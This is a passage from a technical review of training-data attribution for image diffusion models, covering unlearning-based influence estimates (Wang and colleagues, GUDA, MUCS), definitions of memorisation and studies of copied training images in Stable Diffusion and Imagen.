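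Mlodozeniec and colleagues recommend their method for exploring a model's behaviour and for choosing which training data to examine or remove. They say that copyright questions, where the size of the effect matters, need more accurate estimates than the method can give.

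## Estimating influence by unlearning

An influence function computes how the parameters would begin to change if a training example were given less weight, then extrapolates. Unlearning instead changes the parameters directly, by briefly training the model further in a way meant to make it behave as if it had never seen certain data. We then measure how the loss has changed.

To find which training images influenced a generated picture $x$, we can make the model unlearn a training image and see how much worse it fits $x$. Or we can make the model unlearn $x$, although it was never in the training set, and see which training images the model now fits worse.

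### How many runs each direction needs

Estimating the influence of $N$ training images on a generated image takes $N$ runs if each training image is unlearned separately, but only one if the generated image is unlearned instead. On MSCOCO, Wang and colleagues needed two minutes on one graphics processor to unlearn a generated image. At that speed, unlearning each of the 118,287 training images separately would take 164 days.

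After unlearning a generated picture, the program still has to compute the loss on every training image, which took 20 hours per generated picture. Training a new MSCOCO model took 16 hours, although each retraining tests only one set of removed images. Computing the loss requires only a forward pass, which runs the network without calculating gradients. *The Mirrored Influence Hypothesis* (Ko, Kang et al., 2024) found that calculating gradients for one image classifier took up to 11 times as long as a forward pass and used five times as much memory.

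Unlearning units of training data takes less compute when there are few units and many outputs. For ten classes and 2,000 generated pictures, it takes ten runs (one per class) instead of 2,000 (one per picture).

### Why the two directions should agree

Unlearning the output is useful only if it ranks training images as removing them would. Ko and colleagues derive this symmetry from the influence function. By the formula in the previous section, removing the training image $x_j$ changes the loss on $x$ by about

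$$\frac{1}{N}\,\nabla\ell(\theta^*, x)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell(\theta^*, x_j)$$

Now give $x$ a weight of $-1/N$, so that training minimises $\mathcal{L}(\theta) - \frac{1}{N}\ell(\theta, x)$. The derivation of the influence function still works, because it never required the example to be in the training set. The parameters shift by $\frac{1}{N}H^{-1}\nabla\ell(\theta^*, x)$, and the loss on $x_j$ changes by about

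$$\frac{1}{N}\,\nabla\ell(\theta^*, x_j)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell(\theta^*, x)$$

The two expressions are equal because the Hessian is symmetric: differentiating by one parameter and then another gives the same result in either order.

This equality holds only for small changes. Suppose a model estimates the mean of −2, 2 and 3, so $\theta = 1$, and "generates" the number 1.1. Unlearning 1.1 moves $\theta$ to 0.95.

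| Training number | Change in loss on 1.1 after removing the number | Change in loss on the number after unlearning 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | +1.95 | −0.30 |
| 2 | +0.35 | +0.10 |
| 3 | +1.20 | +0.20 |

Removing −2 has the largest effect, but unlearning the output ranks it last. To see why, write $a$ for the difference between $\theta$ and the training number, and $b$ for the difference between $\theta$ and the output. The exact changes in the two columns are

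$$\frac{2ab}{N-1} + \frac{a^2}{(N-1)^2} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{2ab}{N-1} + \frac{b^2}{(N-1)^2}$$

The shared term is the symmetric part. The $a^2$ term appears only when we remove the training number, and it is large for numbers that the model fits badly. With thousands of training numbers, it nearly vanishes unless $b$ is tiny. Generated pictures are a difficult case because a model fits its own output unusually well, which makes $b$ tiny. The second-order terms also matter again when we remove a large group.

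Ko and colleagues measured how well the two directions agree, though not in diffusion models. For logistic regression on CIFAR-10, the effects of removing single training images and adding single test images had a correlation of 0.97 and a rank correlation of 0.81. But they used the ten test images with the highest loss, which favours the symmetry. For a convolutional network, randomness in training obscured the effects of single images, so they compared 30 groups of images with between 0% and 100% of the labels wrong. The correlation was 0.86 on CIFAR-10, but groups that differ so much in quality are easy to rank.

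Unlearning the training data and unlearning the test data can also give different influence estimates because of the unlearning process itself. *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (Isonuma and Titov, 2024) shows that the two estimates match to first order after one gradient step on a single batch containing all the examples. After that step, the two runs compute their gradients at different parameters. In tests against retraining with four small datasets, both methods separated the two datasets related to the test task from the two unrelated ones, but unlearning the test data was more sensitive to the step size and the number of steps.

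The symmetry also requires the measurement to be the training loss. The derivation doesn't apply to other measurements, such as how the picture from a given noise seed would change or how often a style appears.

### Unlearning a generated picture

Simply raising the loss on a picture damages everything else the model can generate. The method that Wang and colleagues proposed in 2024 restrains the change:

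1. Estimate how much each weight matters to the training data. For weight $k$, this is $F_k$, the average squared gradient over training images, noise levels and noise draws (the diagonal of the Fisher information matrix).
2. Look for parameters that raise the loss on the picture $x$ while staying close to the original parameters $\theta_0$, by minimising
$$-\ell(\theta, x) + \frac{N}{2}\sum_k F_k\,(\theta_k - \theta_{0,k})^2$$
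3. Take one or more steps of the form
$$\theta_k \leftarrow \theta_k + \frac{\alpha}{N F_k}\,\frac{\partial \ell(\theta, x)}{\partial \theta_k}$$
where $\alpha$ sets the step size. If two weights have the same gradient but one has a hundred times the $F_k$, it moves a hundredth as far.
4. Change only the key and value weights in the cross-attention layers. The keys determine which text vectors match each location in the image, and the values determine what the matching vectors contribute there.
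5. Compute the loss on every training image before and after, and rank the images by how much it rises.

On MSCOCO, a single step was enough. Wang and colleagues point out that one small step is almost an influence function with a very simple curvature matrix. The difference is that they measure the new loss on each training image instead of extrapolating it.

They checked the ranking with the removal test described earlier. The table shows the average rise in the loss on the picture, in thousandths. Removing random images raised the loss by 3.5 thousandths on average.

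| Images removed | TRAK | D-TRAK | Unlearning the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 5.2 | 5.4 | 5.6 |
| 1,000 | 5.8 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
| 4,000 | 7.1 | 9.6 | 9.8 |

The 500 images that unlearning ranked highest affected the loss as much as about 57,500 random ones, almost half of the training set. D-TRAK's top 500 were equivalent to 55,800, and its scores in the table are within the margin of error of unlearning's. Wang and colleagues also regenerated each picture from the same noise seed to see how much the pixels changed. Removing D-TRAK's top 4,000 images changed them more than removing unlearning's top 4,000, with a mean squared difference of 0.078 compared with 0.061, while random removal gave 0.040.

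Without the restraint from the Fisher term, the selected images mattered no more than random ones. Updating all the weights while keeping this term reduced the rise for 4,000 images from 9.8 to 8.4.

### Unlearning a whole group

*GUDA*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, unlearns the training data. It makes one unlearned model for each group of training images, such as a class or an artistic style. The score of group $U$ for a picture $x$ is

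$$\text{ELBO}(x;\, \theta) - \text{ELBO}(x;\, \theta_{-U})$$

where $\theta_{-U}$ are the parameters after unlearning the group. A high score means that the model explains the picture much worse without the group. The unlearned models can be reused for any number of pictures.

A model trained without horses would not be as bad as possible at denoising a noisy horse. It would turn it into something it had learned, perhaps a deer. *GUDA* therefore gives the model a new target instead of raising its loss. For a noisy image $x_t$ made from an image in the group, the target is

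$$\bar{e}(x_t) = \sum_{i \in D \setminus U} w_i\,\frac{x_t - a_t x_i}{s_t}$$

where $w_i$ is the probability that $x_t$ came from the remaining image $x_i$. This is the ideal denoiser's noise prediction for a training set without the group. In practice the sum includes only the ten nearest images. A second term in the loss keeps the model's predictions for the remaining images close to those of the original.

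The first term would equal the loss for training on the remaining data, up to a constant, if it included a weighting factor that *GUDA* leaves out and summed over all the remaining images. That is a good reason to choose this target, but it guarantees little about a real network. The two losses share a minimum where a denoiser can only copy its training images, and training a useful model on the remaining data stops well before that point.

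Text-to-image models have a further problem, because the remaining data may contain no prompts that describe the removed style. *GUDA* takes a prompt that does, keeps its subject, and replaces the style words with those of another, usually similar, style. For example, "dynamic forms, energetic" might become "grayscale, sketchy, soft shading". The model learns to respond to the old prompt as the original model responds to the new one. This substitution is a guess at how a model that had never seen the style would respond to the old prompt.

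For CIFAR-10, *GUDA* compared its scores for 2,048 generated pictures with those from ten models, each retrained from scratch without one class. For Stable Diffusion, it used 320 pictures and 16 of the 60 styles in a collection. The table shows how often each method's top group matched the top group from retraining, and the total computing time.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | Time | Styles | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
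| *GUDA* | 72.7% | 2 h | 45.6% | 9 h |
| CLIP similarity | 66.2% | under 1 min | 33.8% | under 1 min |
| DAS | 71.6% | 35 h | – | – |
| Unlearning the output | – | – | 4.7% | 159 h |
| Retraining | – | 208 h | – | 46 h |

*GUDA* and DAS perform too similarly on CIFAR-10 to rank, but *GUDA* needs far less compute. On the styles, *GUDA* clearly beats CLIP similarity and takes about a fifth as long as retraining, which here means only further training Stable Diffusion on the other 59 styles. Wang and colleagues' method did slightly worse than chance, although *GUDA* had to adapt it by summing the scores of only 20 images per style.

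The rankings agree much less below the top group. Over all the groups, the rank correlation with retraining was 0.27 on CIFAR-10 and 0.24 for the styles. When *GUDA* replaced the ELBO with an estimate of the log-probability on CIFAR-10, agreement on the top class fell to 64.5% and the rank correlation fell to 0.19, below D-TRAK's 0.26. It is hard to say how good any of these numbers are, because with only one retrained model per group we don't know how much training randomness limits agreement.

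Agreement depends heavily on the unlearning procedure. ESD, a common alternative, lowered agreement on CIFAR-10 to 61.9%, worse than CLIP similarity. Halving the length of unlearning lowered it to 61.0%. These settings would be hard to choose without retrained models to check against.

### Limiting the damage and reusing the noise

In May 2026, Serrà and colleagues at Sony AI returned to unlearning the output. Their method, MUCS, changes both the unlearning and the scoring:

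1. Measure the average loss of an untrained network with random weights. Call it $\ell_{\text{null}}$.
2. Copy the trained model and continue training it on the original training data, while also raising the loss on the generated picture $x$. Each step lowers
$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(\text{training data})\big] - 0.2\;\mathbb{E}\big[\min\big(\ell(x),\, \ell_{\text{null}}\big)\big]$$
3. Stop when the second average reaches 95% of $\ell_{\text{null}}$.
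4. Draw 100 pairs of a noise level and a noise sample. Use the same 100 pairs for every training image, in both the original and the unlearned model.
5. For each training image and each pair, let $\ell_1$ be the loss in the original model and $\ell_2$ the loss in the unlearned one. The score is the average of
$$\frac{\ell_2 - \ell_1}{\ell_2 + \ell_1}$$
with a small constant added to the denominator to avoid division by zero.

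The minimum in the second step limits the damage, because once the model denoises the picture as badly as an untrained network would, denoising it even worse no longer lowers the training objective. The stopping rule also allows more steps for difficult pictures than for easy ones.

Reusing the noise matters because the loss depends heavily on the noise sample. Suppose a training image has a loss of 0.50 with one sample and 0.60 with another, and unlearning raises both by 0.01. The difference in loss between the two models is 0.01 if both are evaluated with the same sample, but it could be 0.11 or −0.09 if the samples differ.

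The ratio in the last step, which Serrà and colleagues call a normalised skew, measures a rise in loss relative to the size of the losses, so a rise from 0.1 to 0.2 scores 0.33 and a rise from 0.5 to 0.6 scores 0.09. It also stops noise levels with large losses from dominating the average, which is a problem for gradient methods too. MUCS takes its noise levels from the schedule used for generation and leaves out the cleanest 30%, which mostly affect fine detail.

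Serrà and colleagues tested MUCS with the pooled removal test described earlier, in which a score of 0.5 is chance. The table shows the average of four measures of how much the regenerated pictures changed.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | Artworks | MSCOCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP similarity | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| D-TRAK | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| DAS | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Ko and colleagues | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.62 |
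| Wang and colleagues | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| MUCS | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.76 |

MUCS had a large lead on CIFAR-10 and a smaller one on the artworks. On MSCOCO, its lead was statistically significant for only one of the four measures, and CLIP and DINO searches did better when CLIP similarity was the measure. Even that one result may be overstated, since the test treats pictures as independent although each retrained model produced 20 of them. Combining MUCS with the similarity searches raised the MSCOCO average to 0.80, so resemblance must carry some information that MUCS misses. On CIFAR-10, the same combination lowered the average to 0.71.

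MUCS took 23 to 57 minutes per picture, at most about half as long as DAS. Using the same noise for each loss contributed most to its accuracy. When the noise differed, the MSCOCO average fell from 0.76 to 0.61, about the same as for Ko and colleagues' method, which raises the loss on the picture without any restraint.

Wang and colleagues' method matched D-TRAK in their own MSCOCO test but is close to chance here. One reason may be that Serrà and colleagues tuned its settings only on CIFAR-10, where the model has no text input and so no cross-attention to text. They also found that it selected many of the same training images for different pictures. On average, the top 2% for two pictures shared 26% to 40% of their images, compared with 3% to 4% for MUCS. This overlap makes the test harder to pass, because a method that keeps choosing the same images removes fewer in total.

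### Does unlearning reproduce the missing-data model?

A model can become bad at generating a picture in many ways, and most of them don't resemble training without particular data. In the example with −2, 2 and 3, removing the 3 and retraining moves $\theta$ from 1 to 0. Raising the loss on the 3 also lowers $\theta$, but $\theta$ passes 0 and keeps falling because squared error has no upper limit. Unlearning gives the same model as retraining only if it stops at the right moment, and finding that moment requires knowing what model retraining would have produced.

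The ceiling in MUCS prevents this runaway, but the unlearned model is still unrealistic, because a model trained without the most influential images would denoise the picture much better than an untrained network. MUCS also has no retrained model to match, since the generated picture was never in the training set. Serrà and colleagues acknowledge that unlearning the output does not establish that the top-ranked training images caused that output.

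Wang and colleagues measured how much an unlearned model can differ from a retrained one. Unlearning a picture changed it by a mean squared pixel difference of 0.093 and changed unrelated pictures by 0.022. Retraining without the 4,000 top-ranked images changed the picture by 0.060 and unrelated ones by 0.041. The unlearned model was therefore worse at the target picture than the retrained one, but closer to the original model on unrelated pictures, partly because unlearning doesn't involve a new training seed.

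The unlearned model can still give a good ranking, which is what the removal tests check. When Wang and colleagues retrained without the images they had selected, the generated pictures changed more than after random removal, and Serrà and colleagues found the same with their own selection. This is good evidence that the selected images matter as a set, but not that the individual scores are right.

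*GUDA* answers the objection more directly because every unlearned model has a retrained counterpart. But its tests compare only the rankings the two kinds of model produce. It shows images from both side by side without measuring how closely they match, and it doesn't report whether the scores are the right size, which would matter for a royalty scheme. It also warns against using its procedure where proof of data removal is needed. Dai and Gifford avoid the problem by switching off separately trained parts of a model, but an ordinary diffusion model has no such parts.

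A more demanding test would retrain several models without the group, each with a different training seed, then generate pictures from them and from the unlearned model using the same prompts and noise seeds. The unlearned model would be a credible substitute for retraining if its pictures differed from the retrained models' pictures no more than theirs differed from one another.

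## How influence differs from memorisation

Researchers measure influence by comparing a model with one trained without some of the data, or by using unlearning to approximate that second model. Researchers who study memorisation usually start from the finished model and test whether it can reproduce a training image, or whether its behaviour reveals that the image was in the training set. A model may copy a photograph even if removing that one file from the training set would change nothing, and an image it never copies may still affect what it generates.

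### Four meanings of memorisation

A near-copy is a generated picture that almost matches a training image. Carlini, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, measured the match by the root mean square difference between pixel values and accepted anything up to 0.15. For comparison, saving a picture as a medium-quality JPEG changes it by about 0.02. A fixed threshold works badly for plain images. On CIFAR-10, nearly all the matches closer than 0.05 were blue skies or green landscapes, which resemble hundreds of training images, so they counted a picture from that dataset's models as a copy only if it was unusually close to one training image compared with its 50 nearest training images.

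Extraction formally requires an efficient procedure that gets a near-copy of an image out of the model without receiving the image as input. If the procedure could receive the image, the definition could also cover pictures the model never trained on. As Carlini and colleagues point out, someone who has such a picture can often find a numerical input that makes the generator reproduce it.

Membership is detectable if someone can tell from the model's behaviour that an image was in the training set. For their strongest attack, Carlini and colleagues trained several other models on random subsets of the data. They recorded the loss on the image in the models that trained on it and in those that did not, then checked which group the target model's loss fitted better. On CIFAR-10, this identified 71% of the training images while wrongly flagging 1% of the others. The attack works only if training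 on an image changes its loss by more than the training seed does, so detectable membership is evidence of influence, but only on the image's own loss.

Counterfactual memorisation is how much including an image in the training set raises the model's probability of generating that image. It is the only one of these notions defined by comparing training with and without the image.

### An image's influence on itself

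The idea of memorisation used here comes from work on classifiers. In *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019), Feldman proposed that a classifier has memorised an example's label if it predicts the label after training on the example but probably wouldn't have without it. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026) illustrates this with a picture of a cat labelled "chair", which a classifier will call a chair only if the mislabelled picture was in its training set.

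In 2021, van den Burg and Williams, in *On Memorization in Probabilistic Deep Generative Models*, adapted the definition to models that generate data. The score for a training image $x$ is

$$M(x) = \log p(x; D) - \log p(x; D \setminus x)$$

where $p(x; D)$ is the probability density at $x$, averaged over models trained on $D$ with different training seeds. A score of 0 means that including the image made no difference to its density. A score of 10 means that it raised the density about 22,000 times.

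If we measure the log-probability of a picture $y$, the influence of removing $x$ is $\log p(y; D \setminus x) - \log p(y; D)$. When $y$ is $x$, this equals $-M(x)$. Counterfactual memorisation is therefore an image's influence on itself, with the sign reversed because memorisation measures the effect of including the image rather than removing it. Feldman and Zhang (2020) make the same point about classifiers in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, where they call memorisation self-influence.

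Self-influence captures only a small part of how training data affects a model, as the example of estimating the mean of 0, 0 and 3 shows. The table gives the change in loss on each number when we remove one of them and retrain. The last column gives the change in loss on a "generated" 1.1.

| Number removed | First 0 | Second 0 | 3 | Generated 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 0 | +1.25 | +1.25 | −1.75 | +0.15 |
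| Second 0 | +1.25 | +1.25 | −1.75 | +0.15 |
| 3 | −1.00 | −1.00 | +5.00 | +1.20 |

The self-influences, found where each number's row meets its own column, are 1.25, 1.25 and 5. The last column, rather than these values, shows where the 1.1 came from.

Van den Burg and Williams avoided retraining without each image in turn by splitting the training set into ten random parts and training ten models, each without one part. They repeated this ten times with new splits, so every image was missing from ten of the 100 models. The models were variational autoencoders, an older kind of generative model that turns a short list of random numbers into a picture in one pass. On CIFAR-10, the memorisation scores ranged from about −180 to 900, with a median of 97.

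A score of 97 means that including the image in the training data multiplied its density by about $10^{42}$. Spread over the image's 3,072 colour values, that is an increase of only about 3% for each. As with other changes in log-probability, even a huge score does not prove copying, because the model may never generate the image or anything close to it. It is also unclear what counts as a high score, and van den Burg and Williams warn against comparing scores between datasets.

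In *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models*, Sule, Yu and colleagues (2026) define the score for diffusion models in almost the same way, but average log-probabilities instead of probabilities. If two training runs give an image log-probabilities of −100 and −110, their average is −105, but the logarithm of the average probability is −100.7. A single unusual run can therefore dominate the earlier score, which averages probabilities. Sule and colleagues also bound the error from using the ELBO in place of the log-probability. This error is zero if the denoiser is exactly right for the distribution that the model generates.

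### Copying by Stable Diffusion and Imagen

In 2023, two groups published evidence that Stable Diffusion copied some of its training images. Carlini and colleagues proceeded as follows:

1. Find the 350,000 training images with the most near-duplicates, and use their captions as prompts.
2. Generate 500 pictures from each caption with different noise seeds, which makes 175 million pictures.
3. Look for groups of at least ten nearly identical pictures from the same caption. Different noise seeds normally give different pictures, so such a group suggests that the model is reproducing something.
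4. Compare those pictures with the training images.

They found 94 copies within the 0.15 threshold and another 13 by eye, or about one for every 3,300 captions. Most of the copied images appeared at least 100 times in the training set. That doesn't show that duplication causes copying, since the researchers had searched for duplicated images. They also tried the 10,000 most unusual training images and extracted none. At the rate for duplicated images, they would have found only about three, so finding none is weak evidence that unusual images are less likely to be copied.

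Imagen, a Google model with 2 billion parameters, copied more. Carlini and colleagues extracted 23 of the 1,000 most duplicated images they tried and three of the 500 most unusual ones, none of which had a duplicate. On CIFAR-10, they trained 16 models on random halves of the data, generated about a million pictures and found copies of 1,280 training images, or 2.5% of the dataset. When they removed 5,275 near-duplicates and retrained, they still found copies of 986. Duplicates therefore explain only part of the copying on this small dataset.

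The number of extracted images depends on the search as well as the model. *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (2026) points out that earlier searches relied on help such as known captions, access to the training set or several models trained on different subsets. The number might be lower without that help, or higher with a better search.

In *Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery?*, Somepalli, Singla and colleagues used a broader definition of copying. They counted a generated picture as a copy if any object in it, or its background, matched a training image apart from minor variations. They generated pictures from 9,000 training captions and used a copy-detection network to compare them with 12 million training images. About 170 pictures, or 1.88%, scored above 0.5, the level above which they saw a significant amount of copying. The true rate was probably higher,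 because they had searched less than 0.6% of the training data. The 1.88% figure is not comparable with Carlini and colleagues' one in 3,300, which counts only near-copies of whole images.

Duplication was associated with close copying but not with resemblance in general. Training images that closely matched a generated picture appeared 34.1 times on average, compared with 11.6 times for a random training image. But when Somepalli and colleagues took the best match for each generated picture, however poor, those images appeared only 3.1 times on average.

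None of the generated pictures matched the image whose caption was used as the prompt. For example, prompts containing "Canvas Wall Art Print" produced the same sofa about 20% of the time, whatever print they described. Presumably many shops had shown different prints above that sofa. If so, the copied sofa would depend on a whole group of advertisements, and the caption would not help identify them.

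The evidence on a newer model is less clear. *Reconstructing Template-Memorized Images from Natural Prompts* (2025) studies templates, which are layouts that a model reproduces while other details may vary. Stable Diffusion 3.5 no longer fully reproduced one template that version 1.4 had copied. Its picture still contained recognisable elements, such as a person in a specific pose, and the researchers matched it to the same source image. They conclude that a model may have memorised something even when a reconstruction fails. That is reasonable, but a pose is much weaker evidence than a copy, because the model could have learned it from other pictures. The researchers also knew from version 1.4 which template to look for. The example shows that traces can survive in a newer model, but it doesn't measure how often newer models copy.

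### When copying and influence come apart

The table covers both whether the model copies an image and whether removing that one file from the training data would change the model's output much.

| | Removing the file changes little | Removing the file changes a lot |
|---|---|---|
| The model copies it | A product photograph that appears hundreds of times | A unique face in a training set of 300 |
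| The model doesn't copy it | A typical holiday snapshot among a billion images | A rare image that shifts outputs unlike itself |

The model could learn the duplicated product photograph from either copy, as it could the clock. The supplement to *On Memorization in Probabilistic Deep Generative Models* reports a real example of copied duplicates. The samples that Ho and colleagues published from their diffusion model included pictures of cars that appear several times in CIFAR-10, with slight variations.

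Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*, measured both copying and self-influence, though in a language model. They trained 1,000 versions of it, each on a random half of 1,500 questions with answers. Some questions appeared five times, with one word or word fragment changed in four of the answers. These repeated questions had lower average self-influence than questions that appeared once (0.495 compared with 1.410), but the model reproduced their answers much more closely, with an average similarity of 0.363 compared with 0.070 on a scale from 0 to 1. Choosing the texts with the highest self-influence would therefore have missed those most at risk of extraction.

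A low score for repeated text is sometimes an advantage. *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021) uses the counterfactual definition because it filters out common knowledge, which a model can recite without depending on any one document.

When a model copies a unique face from a tiny training set, that face is both copied and influential. Somepalli and colleagues trained one model on 300 celebrity photographs and another on 3,000, and both models copied some of their training photographs. A model that had never trained on a particular face could not reproduce it in detail. The three unusual images extracted from Imagen were probably both copied and influential too, although nobody retrained Imagen without them to check.

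We expect a typical photograph in a large training set to be neither copied nor very influential, since the model learns the same things from many other pictures. Somepalli and colleagues generated 100,000 pictures with a latent diffusion model trained on ImageNet, which has over a million photographs, and saw no significant copying.

The case with the least direct support is a rare training image that changes outputs that don't resemble it. Feldman and Zhang trained 2,000 classifiers on random 70% subsets of ImageNet. They found 1,462 test photographs, or 2.9% of the test set, whose classification depended strongly on a memorised training image, and 1,298 of these depended on only one. A single rare image can therefore affect how a model handles other images, but in most cases the training image and the test image looked alike. *SoK* (2023) adds that models also memorise useless or mislabelled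 images, which strongly affect how the model handles those same images but don't help with any test image.

The closest evidence from generative models comes from van den Burg and Williams. In variational autoencoders trained on faces, they found no strong correlation between an image's memorisation score and how close the generated faces came to it. Including an image in training can thus greatly raise the density the model assigns to it without the model generating near-copies. Both measures concern the image itself, so they don't show how it affects other outputs. Kamb and Ganguli's patch theory suggests that an image with an unusual texture could supply a few patches to a picture that otherwise looks nothing like it.

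### When models stop generalising and start copying

Whether a model copies its training data depends on the size of its training set, how many parameters it has and how long it trains. Buchanan and colleagues studied the first two factors by comparing a denoiser that stores some of the training points with one for the true distribution. Their artificial data came in clusters, and their models had $M$ adjustable cluster centres. Storing $M$ of the $N$ training points gives an excess loss proportional to $1 - M/N$, the share of points left out, while the excess loss of the denoiser for the true distribution doesn't depend on $M$.

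In their experiments, at least half of the generated points were copies once $M$ reached about four fifths of $N$, or about 160 centres for 200 training points. After the researchers had fitted the weights of the noise levels to such experiments, the theory predicted the switch to within one or two centres. The four-fifths ratio is specific to this artificial setting, where each centre can store exactly one point. It's hard to say how many images a real network's parameters could store.

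Large networks can store a small training set many times over, but they don't copy it at first, as Bonnaire and colleagues found with faces. Favero, Sclocchi and Wyart (2025), in *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing*, trained models with half a billion parameters on 2,048 to 16,384 images from CIFAR-10. Even the largest of these sets has only about one colour value for every ten parameters. After 262,144 training steps, the share of generated images that were copies ranged from 1% for the largest set to 100% for the smaller ones. The number of steps before copying began was roughly proportional to the number of training images. When they stopped training on the largest set at that point, the model generated good images and no copies.

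The number of training steps before a diffusion model starts to copy its training images is proportional to $N$, the number of images. One proposed explanation is that the network learns what the images have in common at a rate that doesn't depend on $N$, but learns the details of each image more slowly as $N$ grows. The details that distinguish one image from its neighbours affect only $1/N$ of the training data, so learning them takes a number of steps that grows with $N$. The same argument would explain why duplicated images are more likely to be memorised. An image that appears 100 times makes up 100 times as much of the data, so the network should begin to copy it much sooner.

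The start of copying depended more on the number of training steps than on how often the model revisited each image. Switching from small batches to the whole training set in every step barely changed when copying began. But the number of steps per training image before copying begins varies a lot between experiments, so a developer can't take a safe stopping point from someone else's. Bonnaire and colleagues' face models began copying after about 300 steps per training image, while a model that Sule and colleagues trained on 10,240 faces began after about 100,000 steps, or ten per image.

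If the training set is too small, there may be no good point to stop training. Favero and colleagues also trained models on strings that followed the rules of an artificial grammar. About 4,096 strings were enough to learn every rule. A model trained on 256 strings produced valid strings only by copying, while one trained on 16,384 produced valid new strings well before it began to copy.

Developers often decide when to stop training by watching the loss on validation images, which they keep out of the training set. In Favero and colleagues' experiments, this loss diverged from the training loss when copying began. But in Sule and colleagues' ImageNet experiments, the validation loss kept falling while copying increased, so it gave no warning. Sule and colleagues suggest watching the loss's curvature, which is how sharply the loss bends as an image changes slightly. The average curvature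 for validation images diverged from the average for training images at about the time copying accelerated. But an individual image's curvature didn't predict how often the model copied it.

The usual test for copies in these experiments misses copies of duplicated training images, which are the images Stable Diffusion was most likely to copy. Buchanan et al. and Favero et al. count a generated image as a copy if its nearest training image is less than a third as far away as the second nearest. If the training set contains two copies of a photograph, a near-perfect reproduction is equally close to both, so the test doesn't count it.

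### Memorisation without copies

A model can treat its training images differently from other images without copying any of them. Kaiser and Kollmann (2026), in *Beyond Sample Copying*, call this structural memorisation. They add the same level of noise to training and validation images, measure the model's error in reconstructing each, and compute

$$G = \frac{L_{\text{val}} - L_{\text{train}}}{L_{\text{train}}}$$

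If the average error is 0.10 on training images and 0.12 on validation images, $G$ is 0.2. In the image models tested, the gap grew with longer training, larger models and smaller training sets. It was largest at intermediate noise levels. With a lot of noise, the best prediction is close to an average of all the training images, and with very little noise, the noisy image already shows almost all of the original.

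The numerator of this fraction is closely related to counterfactual memorisation. The model did not train on the validation images, so its loss on them indicates what its loss on a typical training image would have been if that image had been left out. When the training and validation images come from the same source, the difference between their losses estimates the average self-influence of the training images. A positive difference means that training images influence the model's loss on themselves, even if the model never generates a copy.

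Kaiser and Kollmann also looked for a bias towards the training set during generation. At intermediate steps, they compared the model's estimate of the finished image with the 20 most similar training images and the 20 most similar validation images. The estimates were closer to the training images, and the difference grew with longer training and larger models. The estimates didn't become less similar to the validation images, so they became more realistic and more biased at the same time. Kaiser and Kollmann tested only models that generate images by class, on ImageNet and the CIFAR datasets. An average bias also can't identify which training images shaped a particular picture.

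Dividing CIFAR-10 into more, narrower classes increased the reconstruction gap. Each class then has fewer images, so the model learns more from each one. A detailed caption can reduce the number of relevant images much further, which may help explain how a text-to-image model trained on a huge set of images can still copy some of them.

Training on an image can greatly change the probability a model gives it, even when there is no average gap between training and test loss. When van den Burg and Williams trained a variational autoencoder on handwritten digits at a lower learning rate, that gap disappeared. Training on one image still raised its log-probability from −178 to −97, which is about average for images of the same digit.

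### What a copy proves

If a generated picture matches a detailed photograph down to its accidental features, the model almost certainly trained on one or more copies of that photograph, possibly altered. But the match could also arise because the user supplied the photograph as an input or searched for numerical inputs that reproduce it. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) warns that an invalid extraction procedure can mistake a chance resemblance for memorised data. Researchers can check for this by running the same search on comparable photographs that were never in the training set and counting the false matches.

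When a model outputs a copy of a work, the copy shows that the output depends on that work, but not that it depends on any one file. For example, the same EVOX Productions photograph may well appear on many dealers' pages that LAION-5B links to, and leaving out the file from only one of those pages would probably change nothing. Connecting the output to a single file would require showing that the training set contained no other version, as Carlini and colleagues did for the three unusual images from Imagen, or comparing models trained with and without the file.

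Carlini and colleagues compared diffusion models that had trained on a given CIFAR-10 image with models that hadn't. They hid the left half of each of 100 images, had the models fill it in 5,000 times, and kept the ten most promising results. The models that had trained on an image came much closer to the original. The models also differed in their other training data, so the result for one image would prove little, but the difference across all 100 is good evidence that training on an image helped a model complete it.

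Some matches don't prove that a generated image depended on a particular work or file. A generated blue sky may be almost identical to a training photograph of a blue sky, but it would look the same if that photograph had been left out of training. When Carlini and colleagues prompted Stable Diffusion for a photograph of Barack Obama, the result was recognisable but not close to any training photograph. It surely depended on photographs of Obama as a group, but the likeness is no reason to single out one photographer.

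Detecting that a photograph was in the training set doesn't show where an output came from. Even a good test can mislead if most of the photographs checked were never in the training set. If only one in 1,000 was, then with the 71% detection rate and 1% false-alarm rate from CIFAR-10, only about 7% of the positive results would be correct.

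## Whether single images or artists matter in large training sets

Most generated pictures aren't close copies of any training image. It is much less clear whether they depend on any particular photograph or artist in the training set. Two groups found early signs that they often don't, at least when the training set is large. In August 2026, Dai and Gifford tested this directly by regenerating the same pictures with each training image, person or artist left out in turn.

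### Nearly the same picture from different images

Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization in Diffusion Models Arises from Geometry-Adaptive Harmonic Representations*, trained pairs of denoising models on two sets of celebrity photographs with no image in common. The sets ranged from one image to 100,000, and both models in a pair generated images from the same noise. With up to 100 training images, each model reproduced images from its own set. With 1,000, the generated images still resembled training images but were distorted in places. With 100,000, the two models generated nearly the same face, which did not resemble any image in either set.

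They had removed near-duplicates beforehand, so the same photograph could not be in both sets, but the same person could. CelebA, the collection they used, has about 20 photographs of each celebrity, and they describe splitting the images by photograph, not by person. The experiment is therefore better evidence about single photographs than about people.

If models trained on any two large sets of faces generate nearly the same picture from the same noise seed, removing one face from a large set should hardly change the picture, because what remains is another large set of faces. This reasoning works only for an image that resembles the rest of the set. If only one of two sets contains photographs of a diving helmet, a seed that produces the helmet in the model trained on that set can't produce it in the other model.

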